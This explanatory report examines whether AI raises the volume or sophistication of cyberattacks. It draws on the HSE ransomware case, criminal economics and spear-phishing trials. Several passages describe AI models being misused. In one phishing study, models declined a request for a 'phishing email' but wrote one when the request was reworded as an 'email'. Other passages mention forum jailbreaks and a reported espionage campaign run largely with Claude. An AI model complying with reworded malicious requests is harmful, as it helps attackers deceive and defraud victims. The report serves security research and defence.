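# Whether AI assistance changes the volume or the sophistication of cyberattacks

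## What counts as more attacks and what counts as better ones

A cyberattack is an attempt to break into or disable a computer system against its owner's wishes. Since late 2022, attackers have had access to generative AI, models that write text and code on request. They have used it to write fraudulent emails, build malicious software and, more recently, run parts of a break-in. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found strong evidence that criminals and state-backed groups use AI in their operations, but left open whether AI has increased the overall scale and severity of attacks, because cause and effect are hard to establish.

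Whether attackers now mount more attacks or better ones depends on what an observer counts and what they compare it with. The terms are easiest to learn from a case, and one of the best documented predates generative AI.

### One intrusion, from email to ransom note

On 16 March 2021 an employee of the Health Service Executive (HSE), which runs Ireland's public health services, received a phishing email, a message that tricks its reader into giving up a password, money or access. According to *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), a review that the HSE's board ordered from the accounting firm PwC, the employee opened the attached Excel file on 18 March. The file installed malware, which is software written to harm, spy on or take control of a computer. Five days later the attacker made sure they would keep access after a restart. On 31 March the computer's antivirus program detected two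 tools that ransomware gangs commonly use, but it was in a monitoring mode and did not block them.

Investigators found no significant activity for the next five weeks. On 7 May the attacker installed more malware, started using accounts with administrator rights and began lateral movement, which means spreading from the first compromised computer to others in the same network. By 12 May the attacker had entered seven hospitals. At one of them many logins failed, and the attacker then probably turned to a known vulnerability (a software flaw) that the hospital had not yet patched. Code that takes advantage of such a flaw is called an exploit.

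The attacker spent 12 and 13 May opening folders and packing files into archives. At about one in the morning on 14 May, the attacker ran the Conti ransomware, which encrypted files and left notes explaining how to make contact. The attacker wanted money for a decryption tool and for keeping the stolen data private. The HSE shut down all its systems, and many staff went back to pen and paper. The Irish government refused to pay. The attacker released the decryption key anyway on 20 May, but recovery still took more than four months.

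Gangs work in much the same way today. CISA, FBI and HHS's *#StopRansomware* (2025), an advisory that the three US agencies updated in August 2026, covers Medusa, a group that supplies its ransomware to other criminals. Medusa had hit over 500 victims by April 2026. Its partners get in by phishing or through unpatched flaws. They start using newly announced exploits within 24 hours, and investigators have seen them use some up to a week before the public learned of the flaw. The agencies saw no sign that Medusa itself discovers zero-days, which are flaws that attackers exploit before the software's maker has a fix. It gets early access to exploits from unknown sources.

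The advisory tags each step with a code from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics (their aims, such as getting into a network) and techniques (their means, such as phishing). The shared codes help analysts compare intrusions, but they don't record how well an attacker carried out a step, so a clumsy phishing email gets the same code as a well-crafted one.

### What "more" can mean

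The volume of attacks is the number that attackers attempt in a given period, but that number depends on what counts as one attack. Suppose that one gang sends 10,000 phishing emails to the staff of 200 companies and encrypts the network of one. An email filter registers 10,000 attempts, an analyst who groups attempts by method and sender counts one campaign, the police look for one attacker, and the insurers pay one victim. If a language model then lets the gang send 30,000 emails to the same companies, attempts triple, but the other three counts may not change. Even victims can be hard to count. In the Irish case, the ransomware ran at the HSE and at six hospitals, which could be counted as one victim or seven.

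Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, split volume into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each makes per year. Uplift generally means what an attacker can do with AI beyond what the same attacker could do with other available tools. The paper's "volume uplift" is the number of attackers multiplied by attempts per attacker with AI, divided by the same product without AI. The split is useful because more attackers would suggest that AI has made it easier to become one, while more attempts per attacker would suggest that AI saves labour for existing attackers.

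### What "better" can mean

Sophistication is how much skill an attack shows. Analysts can judge it by novelty, stealth, how closely the attacker tailors the attack to the target, and how well the attacker adapts when something fails. An attack can score high on one of these and low on another. Medusa scores low on novelty because it gets its exploits from others, and low on tailoring because it picks victims opportunistically by looking for unpatched software. Yet its members take care to stay hidden. They choose remote-access tools that the victim already uses, and they turn off the built-in Windows antivirus while stealing passwords, then turn it back on.

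Gunra is a ransomware group that emerged in 2025. According to *#StopRansomware* (2026), an advisory from the FBI, CISA, DC3, NSA, USSS and South Korea's police (KNPA), the group adapted when it met a login page that required one-time codes. Its members altered the page's files so that the page would always accept a code they chose.

Volume and sophistication are both distinct from the success rate, which is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's aim, such as stealing a password or encrypting a network. The success rate depends on the defender as much as on the attacker. The Irish attacker disabled a national health service with what PwC called "relatively well-known techniques and software". PwC thought a more sophisticated attack might have begun with intelligence gathering. It also listed factors that would have made the damage worse, including self-spreading ransomware and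 deliberate targeting of medical devices. A devastating attack is therefore poor evidence of a skilled attacker, and a rising success rate may only mean that defences have weakened.

### Why speed fits neither heading

*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarised a year of investigations by the security firm Mandiant. The median time between a break-in and the intruders handing their access to a second gang fell from more than 8 hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. This took organisation more than skill, because the gang that breaks in now often installs the second gang's preferred malware during the initial infection. Attacks became slower overall, however, as the median dwell time (how long attackers spend in a network before anyone notices) rose from 11 days to 14.

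Working faster can raise either the number of attacks or their success rate. An operator who can do a week's work in a day can attack seven times as many networks, or can leave each defender less time to react. The HSE had several chances to stop its attacker, including the antivirus alert in March, a hospital's warning on 12 May and an email from its security provider on 13 May about at least 16 affected systems. An attacker with the same tools and skill who went from phishing email to encryption in a single day would have left the HSE almost none of those chances.

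*Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, an analysis from the think tank CSIS, argues that AI mainly helps attackers run existing methods faster and more cheaply, which it calls "a change in timelines, not in type". That may be right about methods, but the harm could still grow, because a method that defenders used to catch in time can start to work once it runs faster.

### Putting the pieces together

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, write the harm from one type of attack over a year as a product:

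expected harm = attempts × success rate × loss per success

The harm due to AI is the total harm with AI minus the total without it, and the increase can come from any of the three factors. A count of attempts alone isn't enough to determine that harm, as some invented numbers illustrate.

| Case | Attempts | Success rate | Victims | Loss per victim | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 2% | 20 | $50,000 | $1 million |
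| Twice the attempts, half the success rate | 2,000 | 1% | 20 | $50,000 | $1 million |
| Same attempts, twice the success rate | 1,000 | 4% | 40 | $50,000 | $2 million |
| Same attempts, richer victims | 1,000 | 2% | 20 | $150,000 | $3 million |

Someone who counted only attempts would see a doubling in the second row, where the harm has not changed, and no change in the last two, where it has doubled and tripled. The second row is quite realistic. When attempts become cheaper, attackers try less promising targets, as the economics of break-even costs would predict, and the success rate falls. Murray and colleagues also have names for the changes in the last two rows. "Efficacy uplift" is the ratio of the success rate with AI to the success rate without it, and "target uplift" is a new ability to attack larger and better-defended victims.

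The success rate is the product of the success rates of the individual steps, because an attack of this kind fails if any necessary step fails. If the phishing email works one time in ten, lateral movement one time in four and encryption nine times in ten, the whole attack succeeds 2.25% of the time. Doubling the email's success rate raises that figure to 4.5%, while flawless encryption software raises it from 2.25% to only 2.5%. Help from AI therefore matters most at the steps where attackers usually fail. Murray and colleagues used the same logic to save effort when they asked experts for estimates, skipping any factor that was already at 85% or more without AI.

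### Four things AI could be doing

AI could change attacks in at least four ways, and each would leave a different pattern.

| Effect of AI | What would change | What would stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| More attacks of the same quality | Attempts rise | The mix of crude and skilled attacks |
| Better attacks in the same number | Known attackers show more skill than they used to, and succeed more often against equal defences | Attempts |
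| Weak attackers raised to an average level | Crude attacks become rare, and newcomers use methods that once took training | The best attacks |
| The strongest attackers made stronger | A few attacks do what nobody had managed before | The total count and the typical attack |

Average sophistication could rise in every row but the first, so it would do little to distinguish them. The spread in sophistication between attacks is more informative. If AI mainly helps weak attackers, the crudest attacks disappear and the spread narrows, while if it mainly helps the strongest, a few extreme cases appear and the spread widens. The best evidence would come from following the same attackers before and after they started using AI. Defenders use AI too, so a flat success rate could mean either that attacks have not improved or that attacks and defences have improved together.

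These effects can also combine, or not fit neatly into any one row. CSIS argues that moderately skilled attackers gain most. Weak attackers often cannot spot the mistakes in a model's code, and elite attackers already had the abilities it offers. Those in between can check the output but used to lack the staff to work at scale. The argument about weak attackers depends on models making mistakes that need an expert to fix, so it weakens as models improve.

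Murray and colleagues modelled nine attack scenarios, from amateur phishing to state espionage, and found that neither weak nor strong attackers consistently gained more from AI. The numbers of attackers and attempts, the success rates and the damage all contributed to the increase in risk, in proportions that varied by scenario. In the ransomware scenarios, AI drew more attackers towards small firms and hardly any towards large ones. These results were calculated from opinions. Nine human experts gave estimates for one scenario, and a language model playing the part of experts gave estimates for the full set. The language model's estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower than the humans'. The researchers call their figures illustrative.

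### Would it have happened anyway?

Uplift is measured against what the same attacker would have done without AI, which nobody can observe. Suppose that criminals launch 1,000 attacks every year and that the share involving AI grows from 10% to 80%. The number of AI-assisted attacks rises from 100 to 800, but the total number of attacks stays the same.

Gunra shows how much help attackers can get without a language model. Its ransomware appears to derive from the leaked source code of Conti, the program that hit the HSE. The code leaked in 2022. Since January 2026, the group has given its partners a kit with instructions for building their own version, so a newcomer can have working ransomware without writing any code. If the same newcomer had asked a model to write it, the result would look like a striking case of AI-assisted crime, but the uplift might be close to zero because the kit was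 already available.

A change that coincides with the spread of AI can also have a different cause. Kutscher attributes the fall from 8 hours to 22 seconds in Mandiant's records to specialisation and cooperation among criminals, although it happened in the years when generative AI spread. Kutscher adds that Mandiant does not regard 2025 as the year when breaches were the direct result of AI. Bengio and colleagues similarly note that a rise in attack counts could come from AI or from better detection.

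The baseline is uncertain because calculating a success rate requires data on failed attacks, which Murray and colleagues found are rare. Attackers reveal little, and mostly about attacks that worked. Victims can report only the attacks they detect, and they often keep quiet to protect their reputation. A controlled experiment avoids this problem by giving one group of people AI and another only the internet, but it studies volunteers on set tasks instead of criminals at work.

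It is also hard to know whether an attacker used AI at all. A well-written phishing email doesn't show whether a person or an AI wrote it. CSIS adds that AI can erase the habits of language and coding that analysts use to recognise particular groups. This makes it harder to follow one attacker over time, which would be the most useful comparison. Some uses do leave traces. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, investigated an intrusion run with AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps on their own, and found signs such as neatly structured notes and leftover Python files. But the cases that investigators can recognise are unlikely to be typical, because an attacker who only asks a chatbot to polish an email leaves no such traces and a careful attacker can delete them.

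AI companies can see the requests an attacker typed, which victims cannot, but they see less of what happened on the victims' systems. Outsiders can rarely combine the two kinds of evidence. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-backed group had used its model Claude to carry out most of an espionage campaign. It did not publish indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let an organisation search its own systems for a known intruder. Academic critics objected in the University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* that defenders therefore had no way to find out whether they had been targeted.

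## What economics predicts when attacks become cheaper

Criminals who attack for money can continue only if an attack earns more, on average, than it costs. In the early 2010s, the Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley used that constraint to work out which attacks criminals would attempt. His models predate generative AI, but they make fairly definite predictions about what happens when attacks become cheaper.

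### Mass attacks and targeted attacks

*The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (Herley, 2010) divides attacks by how their costs grow with the number of targets. The cost of a scalable attack, such as a mass phishing email, hardly rises with each extra target. A targeted attack takes labour for every target, so attacking twice as many costs twice as much. The standard example is spear phishing, in which the attacker has to research a particular person or organisation to tailor the message to them.

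For the same money, a targeted attack reaches far fewer people than a mass one. Herley took a spam campaign that sent 350 million emails and earned about $2,800, and assumed that it broke even. For the same $2,800, an attacker who spent an hour of minimum-wage labour on each target could reach 386 people. In an experiment that Herley cited, generic phishing emails worked on 16% of recipients and targeted ones on 72%, but that 4.5-fold improvement can't make up for an audience almost a million times smaller. Targeted attackers therefore need victims worth far more than average and a way to identify them.

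The spammer could not afford to add some tailoring by hand either. The campaign earned less than a thousandth of a cent per email. Even if tailoring had multiplied that by 4.5, it would have been worth at most about three thousandths of a cent per email, too little to pay for any human labour.

Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, used similar reasoning to explain why most internet users escape harm each year, even though many have poor security. Knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally open a bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than those few accounts are worth. The cost of this research protects people with such weak passwords, and a language model that can search and read for attackers could reduce it.

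### Why scammers want to be disbelieved

Attackers also lose money on people who look promising but never pay. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, calls these people the attacker's false positives. Suppose that an attack costs C, that a success brings a net gain of G, and that a share d of the population would pay up if attacked. Attacking everyone is profitable only if

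d > C / (G + C)

If 1% of people would pay, an attacker who targets everyone must net at least 99 times the cost of an attack from each success to break even. When a success earns less than that, the attacker has to choose targets and will sometimes choose the wrong ones.

This explains the scam emails that offer a share of a West African fortune. Sending them costs almost nothing, but corresponding with each person who replies takes hours. A more believable story would attract more replies, many from people who would see through the scam before sending any money. The absurd story deters those people from replying.

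In one of Herley's worked examples, one person in 100 is a viable victim, a success earns nine times the cost of an attack, and the attacker can rank people imperfectly by how promising they look. Profit is highest when the attacker goes after the top 1.6% of the population, and about one attack in five succeeds. Herley did not calculate what happens if the cost falls to one-eleventh and the gain stays the same, but his curve implies that the attacker should then go after about 19% of the population, and that about one attack in 23 would succeed. Attempts would rise more than elevenfold and victims 2.4-fold.

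Absurd opening emails should also become rarer, because a scammer whose chatbot handles the replies can tolerate more wasted conversations and so can write a more plausible email.

### The break-even point

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a tailored attack costs $50, mostly in labour, and a success pays $2,000. The attacker breaks even if 2.5% of attacks succeed. If AI cuts the cost to $0.50, the break-even rate falls to 0.025%. How many more targets become profitable to attack depends on how the chance of success varies among potential targets.

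| Targets | Chance of success | Expected income per attack | Worth attacking at $50? | Worth attacking at $0.50? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5% | $100 | Yes | Yes |
| 9,000 | 1% | $20 | No | Yes |
| 90,000 | 0.1% | $2 | No | Yes |
| 900,000 | 0.01% | $0.20 | No | No |

At the old price, the attacker attacks 1,000 people and gets 50 victims. At the new price, it is profitable to attack 100,000 people, and 230 of them become victims. The attacker spends $50,000 in both cases. Attempts rise a hundredfold but victims only 4.6-fold, so the success rate drops from 5% to 0.23%. Attacking poorer people also becomes profitable. At a 2.5% success rate, an attacker used to need $2,000 from each victim to break even and now needs only $20.

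The fall in price increases both volume and tailoring because attackers send more tailored attacks. The 99,000 additional targets used to get a generic email or nothing. If they used to get a generic email, the total number of messages may not change, and an email filter that counts messages would miss the shift. An analyst who read the messages would see much more tailoring and might conclude that attackers had become more skilled, when they had only found a cheaper way to do the same work.

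Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* that language models let attackers tailor attacks to many victims at once, when previously they had to choose between reaching many victims and tailoring attacks to a few. To test part of this idea, they ran models on half a million emails from the collapsed energy company Enron, as a stand-in for files on a hacked computer. A language model found over 600 passwords, and more than 95% of its finds were correct. A conventional scanning tool found about half as many, with just under 70% correct. A model also discovered, without human help, that an executive was having an affair with a colleague. Ordinary ransomware attackers make the same threat to everyone, but an attacker with such a tool could threaten to expose whatever each victim most wants to keep private.

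Running the language model cost $60 to $100, or one or two hundredths of a cent per email, compared with $1.50 in total for the conventional tool. An extortionist could easily afford that, but it is still several times what Herley's spammer could have paid. At early 2025 prices, this kind of tailoring was worthwhile for attacks on valuable victims but not for bulk spam. However, prices were falling fast. Carlini and colleagues note that one small model was already more precise than the original GPT-4 was at launch, at a hundredth of the price.

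The same logic applies to software flaws. An exploit for a program with 10 million users costs more to develop than one for a program with 10,000, but not a thousand times more, so attackers concentrate on popular programs. Allodi and Massacci modelled how this upfront cost affects mass attackers and predicted that they would mostly choose flaws that are easy to exploit and be slow to take up new ones. A large set of recorded attacks matched these predictions. If AI lowers the upfront cost, attackers should target obscure programs more often and start using new flaws sooner.

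### What stays expensive

A criminal has to choose a target, break in and then turn the access into money. In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (2016), Herley argues that the last step is much harder than it looks. Banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud, so thieves recruit money mules, who receive a reversible transfer and send the money on by an irreversible route. A mule can handle one or two transfers before the bank notices. The supply of mules, rather than stolen passwords, limits how much thieves can take, which would explain why stolen bank logins sell for a tiny fraction of the balance in the account.

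Suppose the attacker in the illustrative example has mules who can handle only 60 payments. At $0.50 per attack, the attacker gets 50 victims from the best 1,000 targets and the other ten from 1,000 targets in the second group. Attempts double instead of rising a hundredfold, and victims rise by 20%. Profit still more than doubles, from $50,000 to $119,000, because attacks now cost almost nothing. With such a limit, AI can make crime much more profitable without making it much more common, at least until attackers spend the extra profit on more mules.

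Other steps may get cheaper at different rates. Bargaining with a ransomware victim mostly means writing messages, so AI could take over much of it. AI helps less with moving the money, which depends on banks and accomplices. The price of stolen access is harder to predict. If AI helps gangs exploit networks they are already in but not break into new ones, gangs will compete for the available access and its price will rise. If AI makes break-ins cheaper, access will become plentiful and lose value. Herley thought in 2010 that this had already happened to hijacked computers.

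Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, describe a criminal economy in which specialists rent out tools and infrastructure to customers with little technical skill. Earlier research had found that many of the people who keep these services running are bored, overworked and badly paid. According to Hughes and colleagues, the main obstacles to growth are administration, customer management and cashing out, and programming is a fairly marginal skill. If so, AI that writes code would speed up work that was not limiting growth. AI agents that ran servers and answered customers could do more to help these businesses grow.

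### What criminals do with AI, judging by their forums

Hughes and colleagues searched the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre's archive of underground forums to see which uses of AI have caught on. They found 97,895 threads from November 2022 to December 2025 that contained AI-related terms, and studied about 3,200 of them closely. They later added data up to July 2026.

Forum members talked a lot about "dark AI", chatbots that sellers advertised as having no restrictions on criminal use, but hardly anyone described getting useful results from them. People who said they had built one such product admitted it was just an unrestricted ChatGPT. Jailbreaks, tricks for getting around the restrictions in mainstream models, became hard to find after late 2024 and often stopped working within a week. Evading restrictions takes criminals time, which partly offsets the savings from AI.

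AI was adopted mainly by businesses that already relied on bulk and automation, such as junk websites that earn advertising money, fake social media accounts and some romance scams. Through the end of 2025, the researchers found no market for AI agents that would run a criminal service's servers or cash out its earnings. Use of Anthropic's model Claude for general programming rose sharply in January 2026, much as it did in legitimate companies, and agents began to take over some administrative chores. But people kept announcing software they had finished with AI, then complaining that they could not make money from it.

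The forums also show signs of the falling returns that Herley predicted for mass-produced attacks. Operators of junk websites complained they earned less from each site, partly because Google's AI summaries kept readers away, and responded by using AI to produce more sites. Romance scammers said possible victims had become warier or were talking to companion chatbots instead. Some scammers moved to fewer, more personal conversations at higher prices, so some criminals may do better by selling human attention when everyone can automate.

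This evidence comes from forums that anyone can join, so it reveals little about closed ransomware groups and nothing about state hackers. People with a profitable method also have good reason to keep it secret. Hughes and colleagues reply that a method that worked would soon have led to guides and services for sale, as earlier innovations did. That argument is reasonable for beginners' tools, but less convincing for a gang that earns more by using a tool than by selling it.

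### Does AI replace skill or multiply it?

Hughes and colleagues conclude that AI helps people more the more skilled they already are. Experienced programmers on the forums saved time with it, while beginners often could not tell what had gone wrong in the code or what to ask for next. One member posted a recipe for using a model to hide malware from Windows' built-in antivirus, and another replied that such methods would make a security analyst's job easy. Beginners were still complaining in 2026, after the models had improved.

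*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) argues the opposite, that AI can supply "instant expertise", so a complex attack no longer implies a skilled attacker. Its evidence comes largely from cases published by AI companies. In one, a criminal with limited technical skills used a coding agent to steal data from 17 organisations and extort them within a month.

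Evidence from AI companies and evidence from open forums are selective in opposite directions. AI companies tend to publish striking cases, which leaves out beginners who got nowhere. Open forums attract many beginners, but those who succeed may stop asking questions there.

The two positions may also be more compatible than they look. Beginners on the forums, like Gunra's partners with their ready-made kit, could already get working code without writing any, so AI would help them little even if it replaced programming skill completely. By contrast, someone who breaks into a company network has to respond to whatever they find there, and no ready-made script covers every network. If AI does replace skill, the effect should appear first in these intrusions, and forums full of people seeking easy money would be a poor place to look for it.

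### When defenders invest too

These models all treat defences as fixed. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, asked what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. They model the expected success of an attack as a function of both investments, which they increase in proportion. In their models, growth in investment helps the attacker when investments are low and the defender when they are high. They compare this to a wall along a border. A wall along half the border does little good, because the attacker can go round it, so a wall along all of it is far more than twice as useful.

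Garfinkel and Dafoe applied the idea to the search for unknown software flaws. In a simplified version with invented numbers, a program contains ten flaws that nobody knows about. The attacker and defender search independently with equally good tools, so each has the same chance of finding any given flaw. The defender fixes every flaw it finds, and the attacker needs to find only one that the defender missed.

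| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Chance that the attacker ends up with a usable flaw |
|---|---|
| 1% | 9% |
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 90% | 61% |
| 99% | 9% |

As the tools improve, defenders first become much worse off and then recover. If AI keeps getting better at finding flaws, and software makers use it as much as attackers do, zero-days could become more common for a while and then rare.

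The argument applies less well to most ordinary attacks. The intruder in the Irish health service used an email attachment and probably a flaw that already had a fix, so better tools for finding flaws would not have helped. Such tools might even hurt organisations that are slow to install updates, because every published fix gives attackers a clue about where the flaw was. Updates also can't stop people from trusting phishing messages, although better filters can block more of the messages.

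The result also depends on whether both sides invest. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), which deals with organisations that lag behind in security, points out that an attacker who invests gains an advantage over a defender who does not. Small firms and public bodies may benefit little from a balance that favours well-funded defenders. There may also be no single balance to measure. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) explains that "balance" can refer to relative spending, the extent of the damage or how hard it is to attack, and these need not change together.

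Defenders may find a rise in volume easier to handle than a rise in speed. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) models an attacker who must get past several defences before any of them detects the attack. In a simpler example, an organisation has six independent layers of defence that each let through 10% of attacks, so one attack in a million gets past all six. One more layer would offset a tenfold rise in the number of attacks. But if faster attackers got past each layer 20% of the time, breaches would become 64 times as common. Real defences are rarely independent, since one stolen administrator password can defeat several of them, so an extra layer usually helps less than this. Defenders can also slow attackers down, for example by requiring a person to approve risky actions, and attackers often move slowly anyway to avoid setting off alarms.

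The table lists the evidence we would expect if each view were correct. Many entries are inferences, because the sources seldom make such specific predictions.

| View | Email | Malware | Intrusions | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tailoring becomes cheap | Many more tailored messages, each less likely to succeed | Exploits for obscure programs, and faster use of new flaws | More attacks on small organisations | Higher in total, spread over more and smaller victims |
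| Cashing out remains the bottleneck | More messages, but few more victims | The same kits, with AI used for routine code | Little change in number | Nearly flat, while criminals' profits rise |
| AI replaces skill | Newcomers' scams as good as veterans' | Working code from people who cannot program | More attackers, using methods that once took training | Rise with the number of attackers |
| AI multiplies skill | Established fraudsters improve most | Existing authors work faster | The same groups attack more networks | Concentrated among the victims of a few groups |
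| Both sides invest more | Depends on whether filters keep up | More zero-days at first, then fewer | Fewer at well-defended organisations, more at those that lag | Shift towards organisations that lag |

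## Experiments on AI-written phishing

How much AI changes phishing depends on what a tailored email costs and how often people fall for it. Researchers can measure both by sending people phishing emails and counting who clicks. In their trials, AI consistently made tailored emails far cheaper, but the results on quality were mixed. AI did as well as human experts in a small trial but clearly worse than a human expert in a much larger one.

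### A tie in a small trial

The most widely quoted result comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024). The researchers recruited 101 people through flyers and email lists at universities, and offered each a $5 gift card or donation. The volunteers stated their university and field and expected targeted marketing emails. They learned about the phishing only afterwards. The researchers randomly assigned each volunteer to one of four groups and recorded who clicked the phishing link.

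| Group | Email | Clicked | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic control | A spam email from the researchers' own inboxes, toned down until email services accepted it | 3 of 26 | 12% |
| Human experts | One email for the whole group, offering research work to students of any subject | 13 of 24 | 54% |
| AI alone | A different email for each person | 14 of 26 | 54% |
| AI with human help | A different email for each person, which a human could correct | 14 of 25 | 56% |

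The counts are inferred from the published percentages and the total of 101. The journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), has the same click rates.

In the AI groups, an agent running OpenAI's GPT-4o searched the web for each volunteer, usually read two to five pages, and compiled a profile of the person's projects, interests and collaborators. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet then wrote an email based on the profile. Most models refused to write a "phishing email" but wrote one when asked for an "email". The researchers judged 88% of the profiles accurate and useful. Another 8% described the right person but contained little of use, and 4% described someone else. The volunteers had supplied their university and field, so an attacker with only a name would probably profile the wrong person more often.

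Human help added almost nothing. The researchers changed the text of 48% of the emails in the human-assisted group, but three quarters of those edits were minor, such as replacing a word or two.

The AI matched the experts, but the comparison was not quite even because the AI researched every target, while the experts wrote a single email for their whole group. When the researchers asked volunteers why they had trusted the email, about 40% of the answers in the AI groups mentioned personalisation, compared with about 20% in the expert group.

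The groups were also small. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference between two click rates is

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

where p is the click rate in a group and n is the number of people in it. For AI alone against the experts, this gives a difference of about zero, plus or minus 28 percentage points. The AI emails could have been much worse than the experts' or much better, and a trial of this size could easily have produced a tie anyway. The lead over the generic email is more secure. It was 42 points, plus or minus 23, so tailored AI emails almost certainly did better than the control.

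### How the experts dropped out of the story

In this trial, AI-written emails and emails written by people trying to persuade this audience each got clicks from 54% of recipients. Many people know a version that gives 12% for human-written emails, but that figure is for the generic control, a spam email that a person presumably also wrote.

Microsoft (2025) brought the figures to a wide audience that October in its *Digital Defense Report 2025*, which compared 54% for AI-automated emails with 12% for "standard attempts". That wording is defensible, since the control was a fairly standard phishing email, but readers could not tell from it that human experts had done as well as the AI. Some understandably concluded that AI had outperformed humans. The headline of PC Gamer's *People are falling for AI phishing attempts 4.5x more often* went on to contrast them with "human ones", although the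 article quoted Microsoft correctly.

The mistake predates Microsoft's report. CrowdStrike's web page *How adversaries are using GenAI for social engineering attacks* (2025) cited a 2024 study for a 54% click rate against 12% for "human-crafted phishing attempts". Just above that line, the security company described AI-written phishing as at least on par with human work, which is much closer to what the trial found. *Key Takeaways from the CrowdStrike Global Threat Report 2025* (August 2025), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, repeated the error, giving 12% as the rate for "human-generated attempts". If the law firm took the comparison from that threat report, released on 27 February 2025, CrowdStrike had left out the experts within three months of the original paper.

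The ratio of 54% to 12% mostly measures the benefit of tailoring emails. The experiment that Herley cited in 2010, before attackers had language models, found the same 4.5-fold advantage for targeted emails.

### What a tailored email costs

The trial's stronger finding is that AI reduced the human time needed to produce phishing emails. Heiding and colleagues timed themselves researching four targets and writing the emails by hand, which took an average of about 34 minutes per target (23 on research and 10 on writing). Checking and correcting the AI's work took 2 minutes 41 seconds per email. The fully automated version needed no human time and cost about four cents per email in model fees.

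The researchers then estimated profits. Their model multiplies the chance of a click by the chance that a click leads to a payment and by the size of the payment, then subtracts fees and the wage the attacker could have earned in an ordinary job. They took the payment, $136, from industry estimates. They lacked good data on how often a click leads to a payment, so they used conversion rates from legitimate marketing, with a median of 2.35%. At that rate and average US wages, AI alone would make $66 an hour and human experts would lose $31.

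Heiding and colleagues also wrote that AI could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable, a figure that Microsoft repeated. Their model produces a gap of about that size under its most favourable assumptions, with Russian wages and a 7.9% conversion rate, where AI alone earns $339 an hour and the experts earn $6.

These figures depend heavily on the model counting 30 minutes of the experts' time for every recipient. In the trial, they wrote one email for all 24 recipients, so half an hour comes to 75 seconds each. Using 75 seconds instead, the same formula gives the experts a profit of about $48 an hour at the median conversion rate and US wages, not far below the AI's $66. The generic control has a similar problem, because the model counts 15 minutes for each email, while real spammers send millions at a time.

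The cost advantage of AI is therefore largest when the targets have too little in common for one email to suit them all. An attacker also has to build the tool, which Heiding and colleagues priced at $16,120. At Russian wages, the attacker would need between about 2,900 and 54,000 targets to recover that cost, depending on how often a click earns money. The model leaves out the work of turning a click into money, so the researchers think their profit estimates are probably too high. Herley considered that step the main bottleneck in cybercrime.

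Four cents is still more than a thousand times what Herley's spammer could have afforded, so at this price AI is an alternative to writing spear phishing by hand.

### A human win in a larger trial

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam et al., 2026) reports a trial on 7,741 employees of the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany, run as part of the university's mandatory phishing training. The simulated attacker started with only email addresses. A web search for each address found public information on 4,010 people. Most of them received a tailored email written by AI, and 100 chosen at random received one written by a senior researcher with expertise in phishing. The rest of the staff received generic emails.

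| Email | Clicked | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Tailored by AI | 330 of 3,310 | 10.0% |
| Tailored by a person | 24 of 99 | 24.2% |
| Generic, written by AI | 65 of 1,735 | 3.7% |
| Generic, written by a person | 79 of 1,918 | 4.1% |

The rate in the first row is a share of emails sent, and the others are shares of emails delivered. Calculated the same way as the others, the first rate would be 10.4%.

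Here the person and the AI worked from the same information and used the same invented senders. The person had five minutes to research each target and two minutes to write, and still got more than twice the AI's click rate. Only 99 people received these emails, so the person's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 33%, all of which is above the AI's result.

The AI was much cheaper, at less than three cents and about 45 seconds per email, or roughly 30 cents per click. The person spent 11 hours and 40 minutes on 100 emails, or about half an hour of expert work per click. Writing to all 3,310 people in the AI group by hand would have taken more than 380 hours. At these rates, an attacker who switches to AI has a lower success rate but can make far more attempts, as expected from the break-even reasoning.

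The AI in this trial was also weak. The researchers assumed that an attacker would avoid online services to stay secret, so they used small, freely available models that ran on a single graphics card. In an informal test, ChatGPT produced better profiles. Much stronger models had been released by the time the study appeared, and they may have closed some or all of the gap with the human author.

Czybik and colleagues report that tailoring by AI almost tripled the click rate compared with generic emails. That probably overstates the effect, because everyone who got a tailored email had some public information online, while most people who got a generic one had none. The researchers also sent generic emails to about 600 people who did have public information, and roughly 6% of them clicked. The click rate for tailored emails was about 1.7 times that group's rate.

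More information about a target did not make the AI's emails more effective. Click rates were above 12% among people with short or medium-length profiles but only 6.3% among those with the longest, barely above the rate for generic emails in the same group. The researchers compared the profiles with the finished emails and found that the models tended to paraphrase long profiles and drift from their subject, so the emails contained fewer concrete details. People with a large public presence may also be warier. They clicked less often on generic emails too, although that difference could be due to chance.

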